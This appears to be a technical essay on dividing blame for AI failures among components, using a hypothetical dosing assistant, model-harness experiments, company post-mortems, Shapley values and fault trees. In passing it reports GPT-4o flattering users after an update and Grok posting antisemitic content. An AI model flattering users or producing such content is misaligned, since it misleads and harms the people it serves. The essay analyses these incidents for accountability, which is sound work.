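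Replacing M with this rival might have cut the risk by as much as 13 points or raised it by as much as 7, so the model supplier can't cite the third row as proof that its model made no difference. If the true difference is 3 points, the investigators would need more than 4,000 replays per arm for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Even a difference of zero would show only that M was no worse than the rival. If both models leave out the kidney rule in the same proportion of drafts, both fall short of the specification, but the swap can't reveal it. The 3-point estimate also applies only with the outdated sheet in place. If the investigators have the budget for a fifth arm, they should combine the correct sheet with the rival model to see whether the choice of model matters once the sheet is right.

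A working filter would have stopped nearly all of the unsafe replies. The repaired filter let through none in 200, though the true rate could still be as high as 1.8 per cent. Before relying on this result, the investigators should count how many safe doses the repaired filter let through, since a filter that blocked everything would also stop every unsafe reply. The effect is also large partly because the filter comes last in the chain.

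As in the Tempe crash, the effects overlap. The three reductions add up to 73 points, but there were only 45 to remove, so they can't be used as shares of responsibility.

### When one swap at a time is not enough

Suppose the vendor installs a new version of M and rewrites the system prompt on the same day, and the rate of harm rises from 1 to 10 per cent. Testing all four combinations gives these rates.

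| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 2% |
| New model | 2% | 10% |

The new model adds one point by itself, and so does the new prompt. If the effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 3 per cent. The remaining 7 points are the interaction:

10 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 7.

Seven of the nine added points therefore appear only when the two changes are combined. The supplier can truthfully report that its new model added one point when tested with the old prompt, and whoever wrote the new prompt can report the same from a test with the old model. But restoring either the old model or the old prompt alone in the current system cuts the rate from 10 to 2 per cent, a drop of eight points. The separate effects of the two changes thus add up to 2 points if the investigators start from the old system and 16 if they start from the new one, while the actual rise was 9.

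The size of an interaction also depends on how the analyst expects risks to combine. Each change alone doubles the original risk, so an analyst who expects risks to multiply would predict 4 per cent and have 6 points left unexplained, compared with 7 for one who expects them to add. Sampling error is a bigger practical problem, because the estimate combines the errors of four rates. With 200 runs in each cell, the 95 per cent interval for the 7-point estimate would run from about 2 to 12 points.

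A full grid tests every combination, so it grows quickly. With two versions of each of the six components in the first table, there are 64 combinations, or 12,800 runs at 200 each. Single swaps need only seven arms and 1,400 runs. Statisticians often run only a chosen fraction of the grid, assuming that interactions among three or more factors are small. That assumption is poor for a system with a safeguard. In the clinic's first incident, harm required G to fail along with R or M, so the effect of R depended on both G and M.

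A better way to save effort is to run the full grid on only a few suspected components. The grid is worth running when a company changed several components together, or when the single-swap effects don't add up to the total. Investigators also need it when one failure can hide another, as happened with R and M in the first incident.

The method of detecting harm can also hide a component's effect. In the trade-records test, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues changed the harness, the scoring method, or both, for seven models. With the original harness, all seven submitted identical records, so a stricter scorer still left them tied. A new harness let the models' records differ, but the original scorer mainly checked the format and gave 0.523 out of 1 to a model whose records were all wrong. Scores covered the full range from 0 to 1 only with both changes. For a dosing assistant, this means checking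 the dose itself in every replay, because an automatic grader that checks only the prescription's format could make a dangerous model look as good as a safe one.

### Experiments that cross models with harnesses

Much larger grids now exist for AI agents. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested four models in each of four general-purpose harnesses on six sets of tasks, with four attempts at every task. One model was left out of two of the sets because it couldn't handle images. Including some additional comparisons, the study covers 52,168 runs. These are average scores out of 100 for two of the models in two of the harnesses.

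| Model | Software repair, OpenCode | Software repair, Codex CLI | Long-context planning, OpenCode | Long-context planning, Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 32.2 | 36.1 | 31.0 | 50.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 62.8 | 30.6 | 21.0 | 87.0 |

On software repair, replacing DeepSeek with MiniMax raises the score by 31 points in OpenCode but lowers it by nearly 6 in Codex CLI. Someone investigating DeepSeek's failures would therefore blame the model in OpenCode but not in Codex CLI. On the planning tasks, MiniMax scores 66 points higher in Codex CLI than in OpenCode, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that MiniMax works well only in OpenCode.

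The study also measures how far each pairing departs from what its parts would predict. The outcome here is the valid completion rate, the percentage of attempts that end normally with something to grade, whether or not the answer is right. If *v* is that rate for one pairing, the residual is

residual = *v* − (model's average) − (harness's average) + (overall average).

Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI was 17.6 points below its predicted rate on software repair and 14.4 points above it on planning. Averaged over all six sets of tasks, it was only 0.1 points above its predicted rate. A buyer who saw only that average would think the model and software performed together about as predicted.

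These residuals are on a different scale from the 7 points in the prompt example. Applied to that table, the formula gives 1.75 for the new model with the new prompt, because it measures from the grid's averages instead of from the old system. Two experts could therefore correctly report interactions of 7 and 1.75 from identical runs. The residuals also depend on which other models and harnesses are in the grid.

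Swapping the harness can reveal a large effect without explaining it. On a set of office tasks spread over several working days, Kimi completed every attempt in Codex CLI but scored 12 points, against 70 in OpenCode. The researchers looked for places where Kimi stated in its reasoning that it would take an action, but the action never followed. They found some in 6.75 per cent of the Codex CLI attempts and none in OpenCode. But the affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so this fault can't account for the 58-point gap. Finding the mechanism would require swapping one harness function at a time.

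In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found an equally sharp reversal on CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce the results of published scientific papers using the papers' code. The figures are success rates on 39 tasks.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | The model maker's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |

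CORE-Agent was the worst of the three harnesses for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6, partly because the harness changed how the models worked. GPT-5.4 read its answer off a picture of a chart in 1 per cent of runs with its maker's harness and 56 per cent with CORE-Agent, often after giving up on running the original code. Two harnesses could also produce the same score with different failures. Opus 4.5, an earlier model, scored 82.1 per cent in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

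Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and harness are "not cleanly separable". In their data, GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks in the CORE-Agent harness. Opus 4.6 solved all 19 in the same harness, and GPT-5.4 solved each of them in at least one other harness. Replacing the model would therefore have prevented every failure, and replacing the harness could have done so too, which makes both the model and the harness but-for causes of all 19 failures.

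The exact figures are uncertain because most come from a single run of each task, and the reasoning settings differed between some harnesses. The gap between 51.3 and 94.9 per cent is too large to be chance, but the gaps for Opus 4.6 are less certain.

A model's part can sometimes be isolated even when it is not cleanly separable from the software around it. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents gather the necessary evidence before actions such as issuing a refund. They ran five models on 656 cases, testing each model in its own family's harness and in a shared one. Four models scored 2 to 6 points higher in their own harness, while GLM-5.2 scored 37.7 per cent in its own and 41.0 per cent in the shared one. No other model scored below 57.5 per cent in either harness. Because GLM-5.2 scored far below the others in both, the results are good evidence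 of a weakness in the model, at least for these tasks.

Investigators therefore need to measure separability in each case. If the model's effect is similar in every plausible harness, they can reasonably give a single figure for its contribution. If the effect changes sign from one harness to another, they can still report it for the harness that was running at the time of the incident, provided the report names that harness.

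### Company post-mortems

Companies that run both the model and the software around it can make these comparisons internally, and some publish the results after a public failure. They have no other supplier to blame, but they may still prefer to blame a prompt because it is quicker to replace than a model.

xAI blamed instructions for both of the 2025 incidents involving its chatbot, Grok. In May, according to a company statement that Ezell and colleagues quote, someone changed the system prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Outsiders could read Grok's replies on the social network X. They were fairly strong evidence by themselves, since different users' unrelated questions would hardly all lead to one topic without some shared input or a change in the model. Which of the two it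 was, outsiders had to learn from xAI.

After Grok posted antisemitic comments in July, xAI blamed the prompt, not the underlying model, The Decoder reports. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said an update on 7 July had restored deprecated instructions for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* lists some of the instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering.

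Outsiders had more evidence this time, but it could have misled them. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had updated its public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend and told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Anyone could read that line and suspect that it caused the posts. But the deprecated instructions came in through separate code, so the published prompt may not have been everything the model received. If the behaviour stopped when the instructions were removed, that would show that they mattered with this model. To show that the model was not also at fault, someone would have to give other models the same instructions and see whether they behaved as badly. Outsiders can try this with the lines that xAI disclosed, but not with the complete prompt.

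In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter users. The fault was in the model, but OpenAI first responded by changing the system prompt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that this change reduced much of the problem and that the company began restoring the previous model the next day. An investigator who saw only that the prompt change helped might have blamed the prompt.

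Restoring the old model tests the update as a whole but doesn't separate the effects of the changes in it, which included new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI suspected that these changes interacted, which may be right, but it had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so one change could have caused most of it without anybody noticing. Separating the effects of three changes would require training eight models, one for each combination, and testing each for sycophancy. Outsiders could compare replies that users had saved before and after the update, but they couldn't train the eight models or test the faulty version once OpenAI had withdrawn it.

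Anthropic's 2025 report is about serving software, which most users never think of as a separate component. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the three faults:

- A routing error affected 16 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- A server misconfiguration corrupted the output of three models for between a few days and just over a week.
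- A bug in a compiler, the software that prepares the model's calculations for a particular chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anyone who compared Claude with a rival that August could have mistaken a server fault for a weakness in the model. Replaying an August incident after the repairs would have tested different serving software under the same model name.

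Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the first two bugs the company resolved. Anthropic also published code that someone with the right chips could use to confirm that the compiler bug existed. A programmer quoted by InfoQ criticised the code for printing outputs instead of testing them. But if a clinic's overdose had happened in the worst hour, the clinic would have known only that about one request in six went wrong. It would have needed Anthropic's routing records to learn whether its own request was one of them.

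The April 2026 post-mortem covers three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and related products:

1. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers.
2. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
3. On 16 April, it added a prompt instruction to keep replies short.

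Engineers measured the prompt's effect by removing lines from it and rerunning a broad set of tests. On one test, the new instruction caused a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Weeks of testing before release had found nothing because the set of tests was narrower. Anthropic attributes the damage to the instruction in combination with other prompt changes. Removing a line measures its effect with the rest of the prompt in place, so this result can't show how much of the drop came from the combination.

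The deletion bug took more than a week to confirm, partly because Anthropic's test setup differed from what customers used. A separate change to how the product displayed the model's reasoning happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Investigators can miss a fault in the same way if the copy of a product they test contains one extra change.

The programmer and writer Willison (2026) concluded that all three problems lay in the harness rather than the models. That fits Anthropic's statement that customers who called the same models directly were unaffected. The first change is a borderline case, however, because Claude Code sent the model a lower setting and the model reasoned less, as designed. An investigator could call this a harness decision or a different configuration of the model, and would need to say which before attributing the problem to either component.

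This is the easiest of the five cases for outsiders to check. They could give the same model the same tasks through Claude Code and through direct access, though the two setups would differ in more than the faults. For a cleaner test of the third change, they could compare results from their own prompt with and without the instruction, which Anthropic quotes in full. The post also gives the version numbers of the fixes, so anyone with an older copy could compare it with the repaired one.

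## Turning causes into percentage shares

The effects of the single swaps in the clinic's second incident overlapped, so they could not serve as shares. Turning overlapping effects into percentages requires a rule for dividing the overlap. Computer scientists and game theorists have proposed several rules, and they give different answers even for the first incident, where nobody disputes the facts.

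### When a failure counts as an actual cause

Most of the rules start from a *structural causal model*, a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. For the first incident, let R, M and G equal 1 if that component failed and 0 if it worked. The equation for harm is then H = min(max(R, M), G), which means "(R or M) and G". To intervene, an analyst replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and recalculates whatever depends on it. Anything the analyst leaves out of the model or treats as background cannot be counted as a cause. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of a forest-fire model that cannot show that a campfire started the fire because it has no variable for unattended campfires.

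Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, used such models to repair the but-for test. In their original definition, a failure is an *actual cause* of a harm under these conditions:

1. The failure and the harm both happened.
2. There is a contingency, meaning some setting of the other variables, in which correcting the failure prevents the harm. In that contingency the uncorrected failure must still produce the harm, even if variables on the path between them keep the values they had in the incident.
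3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

For R, the contingency is that M halves the dose, because the sheet then determines whether the draft is harmful or safe. R is therefore a cause, and so is M by the same reasoning. G needs no contingency because it passes the but-for test.

The second half of condition 2 deals with preemption. In the variation where M used a figure from its training data instead of the sheet's, the analyst would add a variable for whether the sheet's figure entered the draft. In the incident, that variable would be "no". If it stays "no" while M behaves correctly, the outdated sheet does no harm, so R is not a cause.

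Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later tightened the rule so that analysts may hold other variables only at the values they actually had. M did not halve the dose, so they can no longer suppose that it did. R and M are then parts of a single cause, while G is a cause by itself. Unlike the original, this version distinguishes failures that were each enough to cause the harm from failures that were both necessary. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one, and settles for showing that his is useful.

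### Degrees of responsibility and blame

All of these definitions give yes-or-no answers. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the original definition into a number. If *k* is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on a given failure, that failure's *degree of responsibility* is

1 / (*k* + 1),

or zero if the failure is not a cause. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote was decisive, so *k* = 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the result was 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, and the degree falls to 1/6.

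In the clinic's first incident, G has a degree of responsibility of 1. R and M each have 1/2, because one other correction would make either decisive. The degrees add up to 2, so they aren't shares of the harm. They are more useful as a measure of redundancy. Chockler and Halpern suggest that designers of fault-tolerant systems should ensure no component has a high degree of responsibility for an outcome.

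Their *degree of blame* also depends on what a person knew before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility across all the situations the person considered possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none of them knows which rifle has the only live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

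Suppose M's supplier had expected one sheet in ten to be outdated and the filter to miss one unsafe dose in ten, independently. Leaving out the kidney rule would do no harm if the filter worked. It would have a degree of 1 if only the filter failed, and 1/2 if the sheet was outdated too. The supplier's degree of blame is therefore

0.1 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2) = 0.095.

If the supplier knew that the filter never checked kidney function, the first factor becomes 1 and the blame rises to 0.95. M's degree of responsibility for the overdose is 1/2 in both cases. A lawyer could also argue that the supplier should have known. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ on whether blame depends on what a person knew beforehand, should have known, or knew afterwards.

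Under their measure, a person can be to blame even if their action caused nothing, like the nine marksmen with blanks. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, instead holds an agent responsible only if its action caused the outcome and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. That seems better suited to an injury inquiry, since it begins with an actual harm.

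### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides a total. The calculation starts with every component working correctly, then adds the failures one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one failure turns a safe dose into a harmful one.

| Order of the failures | Failure that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| R, M, G | G |
| M, R, G | G |
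| R, G, M | G |
| M, G, R | G |
| G, R, M | R |
| G, M, R | M |

G completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. R and M get 1/6 each. For *n* components, write *v*(*S*) for the harm, or the chance of it, when the components in the set *S* behave as they did in the incident and the rest follow their reference behaviour. The value for component *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

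where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*.

The case for this formula rests on four axioms, which together allow no other rule:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole effect.
- *Symmetry*: components that play the same role get the same share.
- *Dummy*: a component that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: a component's share of two harms taken together is the sum of its shares of each.

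Those conditions are reasonable for splitting a bill, but a court or the parties to a contract could choose others.

The shares that Shen and colleagues calculated from success curves also add up to one, but they depend on which component acted first. The Shapley value averages over all the orders, so R's share is the same whether it acts before or after M.

### Why the two measures disagree

| | R | M | G |
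|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The degree of responsibility considers only the contingency that requires the fewest changes to make a failure decisive, whereas the Shapley value counts how often the failure is decisive across all combinations. An analyst could rescale the degrees to 25, 25 and 50 per cent, but their definition doesn't support reading these figures as shares of the harm.

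The degree of responsibility is useful to an engineer who wants to know how many other things would have had to go right for a fault to make a difference. Someone who has to divide a fixed sum needs a rule like Shapley's. Both describe a single harm. To measure risk across many runs, engineers can use the importance measures from fault tree analysis.

The Shapley value also doesn't show whether fixing one failure would have prevented the harm, which a repairer needs to know. It gives two failures half each whether both were necessary or either was enough by itself, but fixing just one prevents the harm only if both were necessary. The degree of responsibility distinguishes the two cases, giving each failure 1 if both were necessary and 1/2 if either was enough.

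### The probability of necessity

Both measures assume that the analyst knows what would have happened after each correction. In the second incident M's drafts varied at random, so the investigators can only estimate the *probability of necessity* (PN), the chance that the harm would not have happened without the failure, given that both did happen. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far experimental results can narrow it down. If *p*₀ is the rate of harm with nothing changed and *p*₁ the rate after the correction, then

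max[0, (*p*₀ − *p*₁)/*p*₀] ≤ PN ≤ min[1, (1 − *p*₁)/*p*₀].

For the dosing sheet, *p*₀ is 0.45 and *p*₁ is 0.20. The lower bound is (0.45 − 0.20)/0.45 = 0.56 and the upper bound is 1.

The range is wide because a replay shows what happens with one sheet or the other, never with both in the same run. For example, 45 of 100 runs might be unsafe with the outdated sheet and 20 with the correct one. If the 20 are all among the 45, the correct sheet would make 25 of the 45 safe, or 56 per cent. If the 20 are all runs that would have been safe with the outdated sheet, the correct sheet would make all 45 safe but make 20 others unsafe.

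PN would be exactly 0.56 if the correct sheet could never turn a safe reply into an unsafe one, an assumption Tian and Pearl call *monotonicity*. This is plausible for a fixed calculation but much less so for a model that writes a new draft each time. If the new draft is independent of the old one, a correct sheet would have given a safe reply 80 per cent of the time, which makes PN 0.80. No number of replays can show which assumption is right. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic explain in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) that several causal models can reproduce the same probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular run. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops ways to tighten the bounds on PN when part of the mechanism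 is known.

Even the lower bound requires *exogeneity*, meaning that nothing else influenced both the failure and the harm. The replays meet this condition because the investigators decided which sheet M received. Ordinary clinic records might not meet it if, for instance, outdated sheets were more common for old and dangerous drugs. The replayed system must also behave as it did on the day of the incident.

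Then there is sampling error. The ratio of the two rates, the relative risk, is 0.45/0.20 = 2.25, and the lower bound equals 1 − 1/2.25. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√[(1 − 0.45)/90 + (1 − 0.20)/40] = 0.16,

where 90 and 40 are the counts of unsafe replies. The 95 per cent interval for the relative risk therefore runs from 1.64 to 3.09, and the interval for the lower bound from 0.39 to 0.68. This matters because, as Tian and Pearl report, courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees a PN above one half. The estimate passes that test but the interval does not. If the rates stayed the same, the investigators would need about 1,450 replays in each arm, instead of 200, to bring the whole interval above 2.

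A small average effect doesn't show that the choice of model made no difference to this patient. Swapping M for the rival model lowered the rate of harm only from 45 to 42 per cent, so the formula gives a lower bound of 0.07 on the probability that the rival would have spared this patient. The upper bound is still 1, because the rival might have harmed almost as many patients overall and yet spared this one.

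These probabilities are not shares either, because they add up to more than one. The observed rates give a PN of 1 for the repaired filter, and adding the sheet's 0.56 already brings the total to 1.56. Shapley values can't be calculated from the four arms because the investigators never corrected two components together.

### Shapley values for agents and their steps

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, used Shapley values to measure how much each module of an AI agent contributed to its performance. The agent had four modules, for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting on its mistakes, all running on a small Llama model. They tested all 16 combinations of these modules and replacements running on a stronger model. On theorem proving, replacing all four with Claude 3.5 raised the success rate from 5 to 85 per cent, and the action module accounted for 66 of the 80 points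 gained. On operating-system tasks, reasoning accounted for 46 of the 60 points gained and action for 7. A module's share in one kind of task is therefore poor evidence of its share in another.

To check the values, the researchers built agents from the highest-scoring modules, whichever models those came from. They report that such combinations consistently do better, but their results are more mixed. The combined agent beat the best single-model agent on four of seven sets of tasks and tied on two. In mathematics it scored 83.8 per cent, below the 86.6 per cent of an agent running entirely on Qwen 2.5. The values therefore seem reasonably useful for choosing modules, though the results also suggest that a module's value can change with the modules around it.

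Shah applied the same idea to the steps of a single run and tested it on a simulation in which the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The method assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45, and a third step approximately zero. These shares added up to very close to the true total of 0.91. The effects of redrawing one step at a time added up to more than the total.

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) reports the largest test with known causes, run on simulated agents that handle failed payments. The losses came either from the agent's decisions or from messages that were delayed, duplicated or lost. Shapley values identified the planted cause in all 545 episodes. Repairing one message at a time failed to identify the cause in all 70 episodes where either of two faults was enough to produce the loss, because no single repair changed the outcome.

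The Shapley method took an average of 280 replays per episode. Searching for the smallest set of repairs that would remove the loss took an average of 2.3 and was just as accurate, so Sharma recommends it unless somebody needs the full division. In one episode, the Shapley method split a $28 loss into $14 for each of two messages, although repairing either one would have recovered all $28.

These agents were fixed programs without a language model, so one replay was enough to answer each question. If each of the 280 replays had to run 200 times to average out a model's randomness, as in the clinic, analyzing one incident would take about 56,000 runs.

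Some methods need no reruns. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combines Shapley values with causal relationships inferred from recorded logs. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) use a language model to trace which agent's content supports each part of the final answer, then calculate shares from those links. In a medical question-answering system with three agents, this took 85.7 per cent fewer model calls than trying every combination, and the rankings largely agreed with those from the exhaustive method (rank correlation 0.81).

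The drawback of this shortcut is that the shares now depend on a model's interpretation of the trace. Jiang and colleagues also found that some agents contributed little content but did great damage when they failed, and a dose filter could easily be one of them.

### How much the description of the system matters

One objection is that an analyst can change the percentages without changing any fact about the incident, as the clinic example shows. Suppose an engineer points out that G consists of two checks, and that a dose gets through only if both fail, as they did. Or suppose the filter looks up the patient's limit and then compares the dose with it. An error in either step lets the dose through, and both steps went wrong.

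| Description of the filter | R | M | Filter in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Two checks, both must fail | 8.3% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| Two operations, one failure is enough | 25% | 25% | 50% |

In the second row, R completes the harm only if it comes after both checks and before M, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders. Adding a second check therefore gives the filter company a larger share. Degrees of responsibility have a similar flaw. If M had written the wrong dose in two places, and either was enough to cause the overdose, each mistake would get a lower degree than a single mistake would. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose measures that stop an agent from reducing its responsibility in this way.

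Analysts can respond by choosing the units before calculating shares. If the question is which company pays, each company can count as one participant, and the filter company's share stays at two thirds however it arranges its software. The facts also rule out some divisions. Sharma first tried grouping faults by type, such as delays and duplicates, but in 199 of 240 episodes the separate groups did not combine to reproduce what had happened. Analysts should use parts that they can repair separately, though several divisions may still meet that requirement.

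The choice of reference behaviour has an even larger effect.

| M compared with | R | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its specification, which halves the dose | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Its previous version, which also omitted the rule | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A rival that declines to give doses | 0% | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, the vendor bears no responsibility, and neither does the model supplier. If M would have left out the kidney rule anyway, a correct sheet would not have made the dose safe. Researchers who simulate a missing component must also choose what to put in its place. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists several options for an absent agent, including doing nothing and acting as a fixed reference model. When Yang and colleagues changed their default model, the Shapley values changed. The ranking of the tested models stayed the same in 92 per cent of pairs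 for reasoning but in only 58 per cent for reflection, where chance would give about 50.

I think this dependence is legitimate, since the but-for test needs a reference behaviour too. Publishing the 0 per cent without the words "compared with its previous version" would be misleading.

Finally, the shares depend on the causal model. An analyst might add three variables to record whether the dose was unsafe because of the sheet alone, the missing halving alone, or both. Holding the first two at "no", their values in the incident, makes R decisive without any other change, so its degree of responsibility rises from 1/2 to 1. That contingency is strange because M's error would have to be unable to make the dose unsafe by itself. Chockler and Halpern allow analysts to exclude unreasonable contingencies, which brings R back to 1/2, but someone must still judge which contingencies are unreasonable.

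Leaving variables out can distort the shares more. Sharma tested a method that could change only the agent's decisions. It attributed to the agent all $114,383 of the losses that message faults had caused, and repairing what it identified recovered none of the money. In the clinic, treating the outdated sheet as background would move R's and M's shares to G. The shares also depend on how a cause is defined. In a simulated card game, Triantafyllou and colleagues corrected what they saw as flaws in existing definitions, and the players' degrees of responsibility changed by up to 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the measure.

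Halpern considers this dependence on the model a strength, because it makes people argue about which model describes the world better. This is partly right, since the two sides in a dispute can test an equation by replaying the system. But they can't test a choice of reference behaviour that way, and each side will prefer the model that suits it.

A better safeguard is to repeat the calculation under every description that a reasonable expert might defend. Suppose the analysts repeat it, measuring the harm by how far the dose exceeded a safe 50 mg rather than by whether it exceeded the limit. G's share then falls to 44 per cent, and R and M get 28 each. Across all these versions M's Shapley share runs from 0 to 50 per cent, so quoting 16.7 per cent by itself would be misleadingly precise. But the filter always has the largest share or ties for it, and that ranking is a much safer finding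 than any of the percentages.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) makes a different complaint, that the rules blame whoever contributed most, regardless of what anyone could expect of them. It instead judges each party by what it ought to have known. Its scheme assigns some responsibility to an AI that failed to refer a case to a human, even if the human would have made the same mistake. It may be right to criticise the AI for that failure, but the failure did not cause the harm. Conversely, the clinic's filter has a large causal share for missing mistakes that others made, but whether its company deserves most of the blame depends on what the company had promised to catch.

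### What to state beside a percentage

Anyone who reports a causal share should give enough detail for an opponent to recalculate it:

- the exact harm, and whether the share concerns that harm or a general risk;
- the components, and the reason for dividing the system there;
- the reference behaviour of each component;
- the causal model, including what the analyst treated as background;
- the rule, such as the Shapley value, and why it suits the question;
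- the number of runs behind each estimate and the sampling error;
- the range of results under other reasonable choices.

For the first incident, a suitable statement would be: "M's Shapley share of the dose exceeding 60 mg is one sixth, when R, M and G are the components and each is compared with its specification. Other defensible choices give between 0 and 50 per cent." This statement needs no sampling error because the example leaves out chance. For the sheet in the second incident, a suitable statement would be that the probability of necessity is between 0.56 and 1, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.39 to 0.68 for the lower bound, and that this probability is not a share of the harm.

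## Fault trees: combining component failures

The causal shares in the clinic's first incident describe a single overdose, so the vendor can't tell from them how often overdoses will happen or which component to improve first. Engineers often approach both questions with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harmful event down to the combinations of component failures that can produce it.

Bell Labs introduced fault trees in the early 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, according to Ruijters and Stoelinga's *Fault Tree Analysis*. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, recall that a numerical risk analysis for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back. NASA then avoided such analyses until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

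*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. A review group then urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to use such methods more widely, and the NRC published its *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981. Fault trees are now a standard part of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are and how severe they would be.

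### From the overdose down to the components

The harmful event, called the top event, goes at the top of the tree. In the clinic example, the tree covers only queries about patients whose kidneys work poorly, and the top event is "the patient receives more than 60 mg". The analyst identifies the immediate causes of that event, then the immediate causes of each of those, and so on. At each step, the causes must be necessary and sufficient for the event above. An AND gate connects the causes to that event if all of them must happen to produce it, and an OR gate connects them if any one is enough.

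1. The patient receives more than 60 mg if the draft exceeds 60 mg AND G lets it through.
2. The draft exceeds 60 mg if R supplies an outdated sheet OR M leaves out the kidney rule.
3. The analyst stops at the failures of R, M and G, which are the tree's basic events.

Moving one step at a time reduces the risk of missing a cause. An analyst who went straight from the unsafe dose to the outdated sheet could overlook M's error.

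Stamatelatos and colleagues also give a "No Miracles" rule. If a component's normal operation passes a fault along, the analyst must assume that it operates normally. The vendor therefore can't leave R out of the tree on the grounds that M might happen to detect an old sheet.

The same handbook distinguishes three kinds of fault, and the distinction is useful in a dispute between suppliers. A primary fault happens under conditions the component was designed for, as when M fails to apply the kidney rule on an ordinary request. A secondary fault happens outside those conditions, as when a filter designed for adults receives a child's record. In a command fault, the component works properly but acts on a wrong signal. If M correctly halves the outdated 200 mg, its 100 mg draft is a command fault, and the tree should trace it to R.

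The choice of top event can reverse the gates. If the harm is "the patient receives no dose", it is enough for R to find no sheet, M to decline the request or G to block a safe draft. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) describes a similar trade-off in a car's braking system, which adds a detector for unfamiliar inputs to the classifier that decides when to brake. The system misses an emergency only if both fail, but a false alarm from either can make the car brake unnecessarily.

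### Minimal cut sets and the chance of harm

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of failures that is enough to produce the harm. Expanding the clinic's formula gives

(R or M) and G = (R and G) or (M and G),

so the minimal cut sets are {R, G} and {M, G}. All three failures together also produce the harm, but that set isn't minimal because either R or M could be removed from it. The NESS test used the same two sets to identify R, M and G as causes in the first incident.

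To calculate how often harm happens, the analyst needs a failure rate for each component. Suppose that R supplies an outdated sheet in 2 per cent of queries, M leaves out the kidney rule in 1 per cent, and G misses 5 per cent of unsafe drafts. If the failures are independent, then

P(unsafe draft) = 0.02 + 0.01 − (0.02 × 0.01) = 0.0298

P(harm) = 0.0298 × 0.05 = 0.00149,

or about 15 overdoses in 10,000 queries.

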